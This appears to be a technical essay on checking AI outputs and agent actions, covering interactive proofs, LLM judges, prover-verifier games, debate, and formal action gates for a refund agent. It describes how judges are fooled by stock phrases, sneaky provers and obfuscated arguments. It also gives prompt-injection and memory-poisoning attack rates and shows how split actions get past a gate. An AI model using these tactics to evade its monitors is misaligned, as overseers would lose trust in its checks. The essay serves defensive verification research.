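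*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines interactive proofs with the usual completeness but slightly looser soundness. The checker may accept a wrong answer with probability at most a fixed *soundness error* s (not the s in the retry formula), even if the prover has unlimited computing power and access to the checker's program. Adi Shamir proved that such proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

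Amit and colleagues train models to act as the prover. A *self-proving* model gives an answer and then responds to the checker's questions about it. They propose training such a model either to imitate records of successful conversations or by rewarding its own attempts when the checker accepts them. If the checker accepts the model's answers on a share β of inputs, at least β − s of its answers are right, because accepted wrong answers make up at most s of the total. Each user also has a guarantee beyond this average, since a wrong answer to their own question will almost certainly fail the check. In an experiment, they trained a model to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers.

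The method requires someone to write a checker for each task and prove it sound, and nobody knows how to do that for the cracked lamp. The guarantee also assumes that the checker follows its instructions exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops this assumption for human checkers and bounds their mistakes separately. If a person has a 1% chance of making a mistake during the whole procedure that lets a wrong answer through, extra rounds won't bring the error below 1%.

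### Errors that more checking leaves behind

A judge often accepts a wrong answer because of something in the answer, and that flaw can mislead it again or mislead other judges. Asking a judge twice, or asking nine judges, therefore tends to help less than running extra rounds of Freivalds' check.

Suppose that each judge accepts 30% of wrong answers. If the judges err independently, a majority of nine accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time. Suppose instead that a third of the wrong answers are plausible enough to fool each judge 80% of the time, while the others fool each judge 5% of the time. Each judge still accepts 30% overall, but the majority now accepts 33%, slightly more than a single judge does.

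Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of contest problems. The average judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority vote of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised acceptance to 95.5% for right answers and 53.4% for wrong ones.

By Bayes' rule, extra judges make an acceptance weaker evidence that an answer is right whenever they multiply f, the rate of accepting wrong answers, by more than they multiply t, the rate of accepting right ones. Here they multiplied f by 1.052 and t by 1.026. The extra judges did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. With 64 attempts per question, they raised the success rate there by 4.8 percentage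 points.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such measurements, reports that nine leading judges together carry about as much information as two independent votes. Judges tend to be too lenient. One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, is an exception. In a test with artificial wrong answers, it accepted only 2.0% of them but rejected 39.2% of right answers. Some judges are very easy to trick. Single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Both are old models, but the survey finds larger judges are not reliably safer.

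Multiplying the error rates of several judges to estimate how often they all err is a sensible default when nobody knows how their errors are related. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies such defaults and how new information overturns them. For example, a whole number near N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" were independent, there would almost certainly be infinitely many pairs of consecutive whole numbers that are both prime. But one number in each pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The measurements above have already overturned the default of independence for language-model judges.

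Christiano and colleagues contrast a proof checker, which returns no verdict until it has a conclusive proof, with an estimator, which always gives a best estimate and revises it when given a better argument. An agent should record a judge's acceptance as an estimate too, and revise it if, for example, the judge turns out to accept anything that begins with "Let's think step by step".

Combining different kinds of checkers helps on some benchmarks but not others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines many unreliable judges and scoring models into a single score called Weaver. In Iyengar's tests, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than with a single call to a judge.

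A checker is therefore worth measuring on the task at hand. Iyengar's planner uses a small set of tasks with known answers to choose how many attempts to make, which models to use, and how much checking to do. The best version for each setting came within 0.7 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as "use the strongest model", lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

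### Training a checker

A *prover-verifier game* trains the proposer (the prover) and the checker (the verifier) against each other. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), the prover plays one of two roles. A helpful prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and a sneaky prover tries to convince it with incorrect ones. The aim is a *checkable* prover, whose solutions are always correct and always convince the verifier. No sneaky prover from the same family of models should be able to fool that verifier.

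The guarantee for a checkable solution is much weaker than the soundness of an interactive proof, which covers every possible prover. It doesn't extend to next year's model or to an attacker who uses someone else's model. The paper argues that a verifier only has to withstand the models people ask for answers. This is reasonable for a company that controls both the model and the verifier, but less so for a shop whose agent reads emails from strangers.

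Requiring one model to make its solutions both correct and easy to check can make them less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between a solver, whose only job is to be correct, and a translator, which rewrites the solution in a checkable form. The paper reports no loss of accuracy. It also proves that the game's equilibria, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone, are exactly the translators that are faithful and checkable, though training still has to reach an equilibrium.

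*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that a learned checker can be completely sound, meaning that it never accepts a faulty proof. The method starts with a finite list of candidate checkers and a collection of correct proofs. It discards every candidate that rejects one of these proofs, then accepts a new proof only if all the remaining candidates accept it. If the list includes a perfect checker, that checker is never discarded, because it accepts every correct proof. It also rejects every faulty proof, so the method does too.

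The theorem depends on the perfect checker being on the list. The number of example proofs it requires also grows in proportion to the length of the list. If the list contained every possible setting of a neural network's weights, no collection of proofs would be nearly large enough.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes a different way to help a weak checker, in which a second strong model argues against the first. A judge, usually a person, decides which model is right.

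Suppose an agent claims last year's 1,024 refunds came to $300,000, and its opponent disagrees. The judge doesn't want to read 1,024 receipts, so the agent has to give a separate total for each half of the list, and the two have to add up to $300,000. If the claim is false, at least one of these totals is false too, and the opponent points to it. The agent then splits that half the same way. After ten splits a single refund is left, and the judge reads its receipt.

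In theory, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. These problems may take the computer an astronomically long time, but the judge needs only polynomial time, including the time to read the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge can read only part of the debate, using a number of lookups proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the problem therefore adds only a fixed number of lookups, just as doubling the list of refunds adds one split.

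*AI safety via debate* describes these results only as analogies. The results assume that both sides play perfectly, which would take an impossible amount of computation for hard problems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents debates in which the honest side can always win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Debates about ordinary arguments also face the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can divide a false claim into many plausible steps so that neither side can tell which one is wrong. The honest debater is sure there is a mistake but can't show the judge where it is. This can't happen in the refund example, because the opponent can add up any part of the list. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a new protocol for the problem, but its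 guarantee holds only if the arguments meet a stability requirement.

*How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate requires two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be available. It begins to develop single-prover interactive proofs for the same purpose. The objection has some force when both debaters are copies of one model, since they probably share the same false beliefs and won't challenge them.

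### A judge for proofs in ordinary language

The most detailed test of a learned judge in mathematics comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write and mark proofs in ordinary language, with no formal checker involved. The training went roughly as follows:

1. Experts gave sample proofs a mark of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The problems came from a pool of 17,503 contest problems.
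2. A verifier learned to list the faults in a proof and predict the mark. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its mark and the expert's.
3. A second judge, the meta-verifier, learned to check whether the faults were real. Without it, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low mark for invented reasons.
4. A generator learned to write proofs that the verifier marked highly, and to assess its own work honestly. Its proof counted for 76% of the reward and its self-assessment for 24%.

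The average quality score of the verifier's fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after the third step, with no loss of accuracy in its marks. But the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, and the verifier had been trained partly to score well with it, so some of the improvement may reflect fitting to the meta-verifier rather than better fault lists.

As the generator got better, its mistakes became harder to find. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier vote on the faults it reported. A proof with enough confirmed faults got the corresponding low mark, and one with no confirmed faults got full marks. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human markers. In quality checks, its marks agreed well with those of experts, though the paper gives no figure.

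For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and examined each one 64 times. It used the reported faults to write better proofs, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 examinations, up to a limit of 16 times. Experts then marked the best proof for each problem. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from China's 2024 olympiad, with partial credit for another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

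This is strong evidence that a learned judge can guide a proposer to right answers, but weaker evidence that the judge rarely accepts wrong ones. The proofs for the problems that the system solved completely passed all 64 examinations, but a judge can falsely accept a proof only if the proof is wrong, and the system left just four of the 24 problems without a complete solution. According to the paper, the system "typically" identified the real faults in those four.

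The 64 examinations are not independent checks, because the generator started out as a copy of the verifier and one model did both jobs in the final search. A flaw that the model can't detect may therefore survive all 64. In the experiments, separating the two jobs still mattered during training. Before the generator had learned to assess itself, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws in them.

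### Can a weaker checker supervise a stronger proposer?

The colour-blind checker proves that it can happen. Whether it will happen with current models depends on the premises of the theorems.

| What the theory guarantees | What has to be true | How current systems compare |
|---|---|---|
| In an interactive proof, a wrong answer passes only by rare luck | Someone has written a sound checker for the task, it runs correctly, and the proposer can't predict its coins | Possible for matrix products and greatest common divisors; no such checker is known for most requests in ordinary language |
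| A learned checker accepts no faulty proof | A perfect checker is among the candidates, and there are enough correct proofs to learn from | Nobody can confirm this for a language model |
| At the equilibrium of a prover-verifier game, solutions are checkable | Training reaches the equilibrium, and the proposer in use belongs to the same family of models | Training gives no certainty of this, and new models and attackers are outside the guarantee |
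| In a debate, the true side wins | A truthful debater can find the flaw, and the judge gets the last step right | Plausible where errors are easy to locate, doubtful for long informal arguments |

In all four cases the checker can be weak in general, but it has to be reliable on the small question it must answer. For example, a person who could never audit the shop's accounts can still read one receipt. A language-model judge that has to decide whether a whole solution is correct isn't given a smaller question like this, and the judges that accepted half of the wrong answers on MATH-500 are far too unreliable for any of these guarantees.

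A judge's track record with one proposer may also not carry over to a better one. Iyengar compared 19 scoring models on the wrong answers of two Llama models. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the difference disappeared, and only 9 of the 19 were more lenient towards the larger model. A team that upgrades its agent but keeps its old judge should therefore expect more wrong claims to pass until it resets the pass mark. Resetting it requires a new set of answers that people have marked. A fixed set of tests has no pass mark to reset, so a stronger proposer may need better tests.

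## Checking actions before they are carried out

A checker can take any amount of time to verify that 83 times 97 is 8,051, because the product won't change. But whether the shop should pay a refund depends on what its records contain at the moment of payment. The checker has to decide before anyone knows how the payment will turn out, and if it wrongly approves the refund, the shop may never get the money back.

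An *action gate* is a checker that reviews an agent's chosen action before it is carried out. Agents need one because many tools don't enforce the rules for their use. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes benchmark tools that carry out any well-formed call, so an agent that cancels a non-refundable booking gets no error message. One such benchmark is τ²-bench, in which agents serve the customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company under a written policy. The airline policy includes two warnings that the booking software doesn't check the cancellation rules (*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, 2026). Some tasks are requests that the agent must refuse, and according to *PolicyGuide* (2026), an agent succeeds only if the database also ends up in the right state.

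### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A *precondition* has to hold before an action, and a *postcondition* has to hold after it if the precondition held. Logicians write the two as {P} action {Q}, a notation that goes back to Tony Hoare's 1969 work on programs. An *invariant* is a condition that holds before and after every action.

For a refund of a dollars, write b for what the customer paid for the order and r for what the shop has already refunded on it. With d and m as before, the conditions are:

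- Precondition: d ≤ 30 ∧ (a ≤ 500 ∨ m) ∧ r + a ≤ b
- Postcondition: r′ = r + a, where r′ is the value of r after the payment
- Invariant: r ≤ b, so the shop never gives back more than the customer paid

The first two conditions guarantee the third. The postcondition makes r′ equal to r + a, and the precondition keeps r + a at or below b, so r′ ≤ b. This proof covers every possible order, but it assumes that the payment system does what the postcondition describes. If a network error makes the system pay twice, r′ is r + 2a, and the precondition can't prevent that.

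### One refund through the gate

Take the $620 order from 28 days ago, which a manager has approved. The request passes through the gate like this:

1. *Structured request.* The agent sends the action, the order number and the amount. The gate doesn't read the agent's explanation or the customer's email.
2. *Trusted facts.* The gate fetches d = 28, b = 620 and r = 0 from the order system. It finds m = true in an approval log that the agent can't write to.
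3. *Solver query.* The gate asks whether these facts, with a = 620, are compatible with a violation of the precondition.
4. *Verdict.* The answer is "unsatisfiable", so the gate accepts. It would reject on "satisfiable" and hold the payment on "unknown".
5. *Execution.* The gate, which alone has the payment password, sends exactly the request it has checked. (What it takes to route every action through a gate is a matter for the next section.)
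6. *Log.* The gate records the request, the facts, the version of the rule, the verdict and the payment's confirmation number.

When every value is known, a few lines of ordinary code would give the same verdict as the solver. Most of the protection comes from the gate fetching the facts itself, so an agent that misremembers the purchase date, or was misled about it by a malicious email, can no longer affect d.

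*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate built on this principle, which takes its facts only from actual tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims. The user's messages are good evidence that the user confirmed a purchase, but poor evidence that a manager approved a refund.

Some rules can't be checked just by looking up facts in a database. In *PROBE* (2026), a test environment for flight-booking agents, ordinary code can check 16 of the 20 policies. The other four require a judgment about meaning, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed or whether the agent revealed internal pricing.

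### When the order changes after the check

Suppose that a human colleague is dealing with the same customer:

- 10:00:00: the gate reads r = 0 and accepts the refund.
- 10:00:01: the colleague refunds $620 by hand, so r = 620.
- 10:00:02: the gate's payment goes through, so r = 1,240.

A checker's verdict can be correct when it is given but wrong seconds later if the situation changes before the agent acts. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. It is more likely with language-model agents, because a model may spend a minute reasoning between looking up an order and acting on it.

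A common remedy is to give each record a version number that goes up with every change. The gate reads version 7 of the order and tells the payment system to pay only if the order is still at version 7. The colleague's refund has since raised it to version 8, so the payment fails and the gate checks again. The payment system has to compare the versions and pay in one indivisible step, because otherwise the order could still change in the short gap between the two.

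Version numbers don't track the passage of time. If the gate accepts a refund just before midnight on the thirtieth day and the payment runs just after, the order is unchanged, but d is now 31. The gate's verdict therefore also needs an expiry time. The approval log needs its own version number in case the manager changes her mind.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) studies these flaws in language-model agents. One of its remedies uses a model to label pairs of tools that could form a risky check and use, then replaces each pair with a single tool that does both. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this and two other remedies together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. The survey also describes a follow-up study that found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents. A web page can change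 between the agent's plan and its click, and the agent can't lock a page that belongs to someone else.

### Checking each action against a policy

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) does most of the formal work before the agent starts. A language model turns a written security request into a short Python function with preconditions and postconditions. The system looks for ambiguities in the request, runs tests, and then uses the program verifier Nagini to prove that the function meets its conditions. While the agent works, the function checks each proposed action. *interwhen* (2026) does something similar for a shop's rule about where a refund may go. Its check runs before the call that cancels an order, and a Lean proof shows that the check matches its specification.

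VeriGuard's proof covers the function but not its inputs, because a language model extracts those from the agent's text. The instructions for this step include an example in which one recipient of an email appears only as "Dona Jhonson". The example's correct output gives her address as dona@example.com, which does not appear in the text. A proved rule against emailing outsiders would then be applied to a guessed address.

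On a benchmark of attacks that included prompt injection and false entries in the agent's memory, 51.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash. None succeeded with VeriGuard, or with a simpler defence in which a language model judged whether each action complied with the policy. The agent completed 63.3% of its own tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% with the simpler defence. Miculicich and colleagues also added VeriGuard's components one at a time, and report that the attack success rate had reached zero before they added formal verification. The experiment therefore supports the system as a whole, but provides little evidence of what formal verification contributes.

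Winston and colleagues translate policies on tool use into constraints and call a solver for every action. Yu and colleagues argue that a gate needs much less formal machinery. Their compiler uses a language model to extract rules from the policy document, then repairs or discards faulty ones with simple mechanical tests. One raw rule, for example, blocked the lookups that identify a customer. The resulting gate decides in microseconds without a solver.

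They tested the gate on τ²-bench with a 26-billion-parameter model, counting only calls that change the database:

| Tasks | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 calls (6.9%) |

The airline agent made far fewer changes with the gate, but the number of calls that obeyed the policy barely fell, from 119 to 113, which suggests that the agent was still doing its job. The high starting percentage depends partly on a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm changes, and a more lenient reading lowers it to 36.8%.

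### Contracts on tools and models of whole workflows

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a contract of the form {P} tool {Q}. The system keeps a list of trusted facts, and the agent can call a tool only if those facts satisfy P. When the tool returns a result, the system checks it against Q and adds it to the trusted facts only if it passes.

On one benchmark, the preconditions stopped 17.6% of all tool calls, often because the model had invented a value such as an ID. The postconditions discarded the results of another 11.8%, about half of which were empty. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate was 57.0%, compared with 51.5% for the best rival method. It fell to 52.5% without the precondition checks and to 46.2% without the postcondition checks. These success rates measure how well the agent did its tasks, not how often it broke a rule.

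Discarding a bad result works well for a search, which the agent can repeat, but is dangerous for a payment. If the payment service sends the money but returns an empty reply, the postcondition fails and the trusted facts still show no refund. An agent that tries again will pay twice. When an action that changes the world fails its postcondition, the gate should read the order again before anyone retries.

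Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, check the whole workflow before it runs. A workflow here is a graph of steps, such as "find the order", "get approval" and "pay", and the checking has three layers:

1. *Structure.* Lean confirms, for instance, that no step reads a value that no earlier step produces.
2. *Meaning.* Each step has a precondition and a postcondition, which a language model usually writes. Lean checks that the earlier steps establish everything a step needs.
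3. *The actual run.* Lean, ordinary programs and a language-model judge examine the record of a run to find the step that went wrong.

The second layer assumes that if a step's precondition holds, the language model can carry out the step so that its postcondition holds too. This assumption is called LLMExec. In the refund workflow, Lean can prove that "pay" always follows a successful "get approval", but not that a manager approved the refund, because LLMExec already assumes that the approval step was carried out correctly. If the agent hallucinates an approval, the assumption fails, and the third layer may detect the error only after the payment.

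To test the second layer, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows, then compared three that passed with three that failed. Averaged over five models, the passing workflows solved 58.3% of a set of hard programming problems and the failing ones 43.5%. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. Both gaps are statistically significant, but with so few workflows, the ones that passed may have been better for reasons that Lean didn't check. Wang and colleagues note that a failing workflow can still produce a right answer. Failing the check shows only that the workflow's description leaves something out. In one programming workflow, for example, a step needed evidence from an earlier step, but its type gave it no access to the earlier conversation.

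This kind of check would expose a badly arranged workflow before the shop's first customer arrived. It wouldn't stop an individual payment, so the shop would still need a gate.

### A proposal for financial trading

Rashie's Lean-Agent Protocol would require a Lean proof that each trade ordered by a financial agent obeys the rules. A program intercepts the order, adds current facts such as the firm's available capital, and translates the claim that the trade obeys the rules into a mathematical statement. The trade goes ahead only if Lean proves the statement.

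Rashie claims "cryptographic-level compliance certainty at microsecond latency". The latency figure, five microseconds, comes from AWS's tests of its policy language Cedar, in which a model written in Lean evaluated access requests. Evaluating a request is different from proving a statement about a trade, which requires another program to construct a proof before Lean's kernel can check it. The latency for each trade has to include both steps. Constructing the proof may well be quick for a simple comparison of two numbers, but the Cedar figure doesn't show this.

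Rashie also writes that the protocol directly satisfies the US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule. That rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage a firm's risks, but a proof that a trade is below a limit can't show that the limit is reasonable.

The protocol also labels a trade "refuted" whenever Lean fails to prove it. Blocking the trade is the cautious choice, but the reason recorded in the log may be false. This matters because Rashie proposes to turn failed proofs into the explanations that lenders must give to people they refuse.

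### After a rejection

Suppose nobody has approved the $620 refund. The solver finds a violation and returns the counterexample d = 28, a = 620, m = false. This shows the agent one way the rule fails, but not whether anything can be done about it.

The agent can answer that with another query. It fixes the facts it can't change, leaves m open, and asks whether any value of m satisfies the rule. The solver returns m = true, so the agent should ask a manager. If the order were 45 days old, the solver would return "unsatisfiable", and the agent should tell the customer no. As before, such an answer can't authorise a payment, but the agent can use it to decide what to try next.

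What an agent does after a rejection has a large effect on how much work it completes. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses on the same benchmark, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Agent's own tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
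| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the call, explain, and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

An agent that only receives an explanation can still carry out the action. Adding an explanation to a block doesn't reduce security, and it raises the completion rate by almost 19 points compared with blocking the call silently. When VeriGuard blocked calls without an explanation, it completed about as many tasks as the language-model judge that had no proofs, so much of its advantage over that judge may come from the new plans the agent makes after an explanation.

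Replanning can't help when the rule itself excludes legitimate work. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues' gate let a banking agent pay only people whom the user had named or paid before. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate and never with it. But one user asked the agent to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in a file, where an attacker would also put a false one. The gate refused both the legitimate payment and the attacker's. When there were no attacks, the agent's success rate was 79.2% without the gate and 70.8% with it, though with only 16 tasks the size of the drop is uncertain.

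### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

If an agent leaves the amount open as well as m, the solver may return a = 500 and m = false. The agent could then refund $500 today and the other $120 tomorrow:

- Today: 28 ≤ 30 ∧ (500 ≤ 500 ∨ false) ∧ 0 + 500 ≤ 620. Accept.
- Tomorrow: 29 ≤ 30 ∧ (120 ≤ 500 ∨ false) ∧ 500 + 120 ≤ 620. Accept.

The customer gets $620 without a manager's approval, even though each verdict is correct. The shop can fix this by replacing a ≤ 500 with r + a ≤ 500, which applies the limit to the whole order. Tomorrow's refund then fails the check because the total of $620 is more than $500. The fix is easy because the order record already contains the relevant history as r.

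The Lean-Agent Protocol's sample rule has a similar gap. It forbids any trade above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. If the firm recalculates available capital after each trade, the agent can spend more than half of the day's capital in seven trades at the limit (0.9⁷ ≈ 48% remains).

Checking an action often requires history that isn't in any record. *PolicyGuard* (2026) breaks τ²-bench's airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup, so a checker that receives only the arguments of one tool call can't verify them.

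*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) expresses such rules as formulas about the whole sequence of calls. One rule requires every cancellation to come after a call that confirmed the customer hasn't yet flown on that reservation. The agent first writes a plan with all its branches, and a program verifier called Dafny checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules. One sample plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. Dafny rejects this plan before any tool runs because the plan never checks whether the customer has flown.

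With a plan, a verifier can also check requirements on later actions. For example, an agent might have to read a file back after writing to it. When the agent requests the write, a gate that has only a record of past actions can't tell whether the read will follow, but a verifier that has the plan can.

The agent may still stray from its plan, so a monitor checks each call against the same formulas. On the airline tasks, agents with unverified plans committed 13 violations when they used GPT-5.4-mini and 27 when they used Gemini 3 Flash. Verified plans built from reusable parts reduced these only to 12 and 22, but with the monitor there were none. The share of tasks completed without a violation also rose, from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini 3 Flash, because an agent whose call was blocked could find another route in its plan.

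Across 207 tasks and four models, the full system had no violations. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the same formulas block calls and count violations, and He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. The success rates are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best rival. It cost about $0.80 per task, compared with $0.32 for an agent with no guardrail. On a set of long computer tasks, obeying the rules lowered the completion rate from 30.2% for the unguarded agent to 18.6% for SOTERIA, though the unguarded agent completed only 11.6% without breaking a rule.

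### Machines in motion

For physical systems, engineers prefer to prove in advance that a controller keeps the machine safe at every moment, because a drone in mid-air, unlike a payment, can't be paused while a solver checks its next action.

A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so it can't climb higher than it started, and it eventually comes to rest at the bottom. We can know this without calculating its path. A *Lyapunov function* generalises energy to other systems. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. A *barrier function* is used to show that a system stays safe. It is zero or positive wherever the system can start and negative wherever the system would be unsafe. If the function rises whenever it reaches zero, it never becomes negative, so the system never becomes unsafe.

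Both kinds of function serve as certificates. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, have a language model propose the function and, where needed, the controller. One of their examples is a system with two changing quantities, x₁ and x₂. It starts within 0.6 of the point (0, 0) and must stay out of a circle of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed the barrier

W = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,

which is zero on a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Four statements needed proof:

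- The controller never asks for more force than the motors have. Its formulas stay between −½ and ½, and the limit is 1.
- W is not negative at the start. It is at least 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.
- W is negative in the unsafe circle, whose nearest point is about 1.83 from (0, 0). There W is about −2.3.
- W rises at every point of the circle where W = 0.

SMT solvers proved the first three. The fourth contains a cosine, and the only solver here that could handle it timed out after 30 seconds. A language model then wrote a Lean proof, which Lean accepted on the third attempt. The proof splits the rate at which W changes into four parts. Two of them sum to at least 1, another is never below −0.7, and the last is never negative, so W rises at a rate of at least 0.3.

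When a solver finds a state that breaks one of the conditions, the model receives it as a counterexample and proposes a new candidate. Cao and colleagues verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems (77%) this way, compared with 60% when the model had one attempt without feedback. SMT solvers alone left 22 of the 81 certificates unresolved.

All of these proofs take the system's equations, starting region and unsafe region as given. If the real machine has more friction than the equations allow for, or its sensors report its position late, the proof may not apply to it. In the example, the margin of 0.3 allows for some error. An error of size e in the speeds can slow the rise of W by at most 2e on the circle, so the barrier still holds if the error there is less than 0.15. Engineers have to measure the machine to check this. The proof also covers only one controller, so it no longer applies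 if an agent overrides that controller and steers the machine itself.

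## Three meanings of completeness

Suppose a company offers the shop a gate for its agent and advertises "complete verification". The phrase could refer to any of three properties:

- *Checker completeness*: the checker accepts every true claim of the kind it handles, given a suitable certificate.
- *Specification coverage*: the specification rules out everything that should be ruled out.
- *Complete mediation*: every relevant action passes through the checker before it takes effect.

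A shop can have any one of these without the other two:

| What the shop has | How the other two can fail |
|---|---|
| Checker completeness | The solver settles every question about the refund rule. But the rule doesn't mention store credit, and the agent knows the payment password, so it can pay without asking the gate. |
| Specification coverage | The rule covers every way of giving a customer money or goods. But the solver often times out on legitimate refunds, and the agent knows the payment password. |
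| Complete mediation | Only the gate can carry out an action. But the rule doesn't mention store credit, and the solver often times out on legitimate refunds. |

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936. It concerns formal theories, which consist of axioms and rules of proof. If a theory is consistent, has axioms that a program can list, and can prove the basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers, then there is a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

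Gödel represented statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be about proofs. He then constructed a statement G that amounts to "this theory contains no proof of G". Assume for simplicity that everything the theory proves about whole numbers is true. If it proved G, then G would be false, which contradicts the assumption. The theory therefore doesn't prove G. That makes G true, so the theory doesn't prove its negation either. (Rosser's version needs only consistency, but takes more work.)

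It follows that no sound checker can be complete for all the truths of arithmetic, whatever certificates it accepts. But the theorem shows only that each such theory misses some statement, and gives no reason to think that the statement about the shop's refund is one of them. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion people sometimes draw, that nobody can fully verify software or an AI agent's decisions. A stronger theory can also prove G, although it will miss some other statement.

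The refund rule doesn't need a theory of this kind, because it only compares whole numbers with fixed limits and combines the results with "and" and "or". In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition, but without multiplication of one variable by another, is complete, and that a mechanical procedure can decide every statement in it. A program can therefore always determine whether the refund rule allows a given kind of order.

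### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, published in 1953, covers any property of programs that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how it is written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program will ever order a payment above $500. For any program P and an input for it, we can write a new program that runs P on that input and, if P stops, orders a payment of $501. The new program orders a payment above $500 exactly when P stops. The algorithm could therefore tell whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

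Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives a correct yes or no for every program, but proofs about particular programs are still possible. For example, a one-line proof shows that a payment program that outputs the smaller of a and 500 never pays more than $500. A verifier can avoid this limit by sometimes answering "unknown", or by rejecting any program that arrives without a proof, as Necula's proof-carrying code does.

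People have verified much larger programs than this one. AI Engineer (2026) describes a project in which AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean in about a week. A 32,000-line proof shows that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) returns the original.

### How Cedar makes every question decidable

Another way around Rice's theorem is to write rules in a language that can't express the troublesome programs. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language that AWS designed for this purpose. Cedar has no general loops, so every evaluation finishes, and evaluating a policy changes nothing else in the system.

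Analysing a policy is harder than evaluating it, because the answer has to hold for every possible request and every possible set of stored data. In one example, a to-do application bars interns from creating lists, and a rewrite of its rules accidentally stops them from viewing their own lists too. A solver can compare the two versions the same way it compares two translations of the refund rule. Here it finds a request that only the old version allows, in which an intern asks to see his own lists.

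Groups of users made this difficult. A Cedar group can belong to another group, but never to itself, even indirectly. If the translation leaves this condition out, the solver can return impossible counterexamples, such as one in which two teams belong to each other. If the translation states the condition for all groups, the solver may time out or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues therefore state it only for the finite set of groups and other items that the policies can refer to. This keeps every question decidable, meaning that a correct procedure will eventually answer it, though not necessarily within a given time limit.

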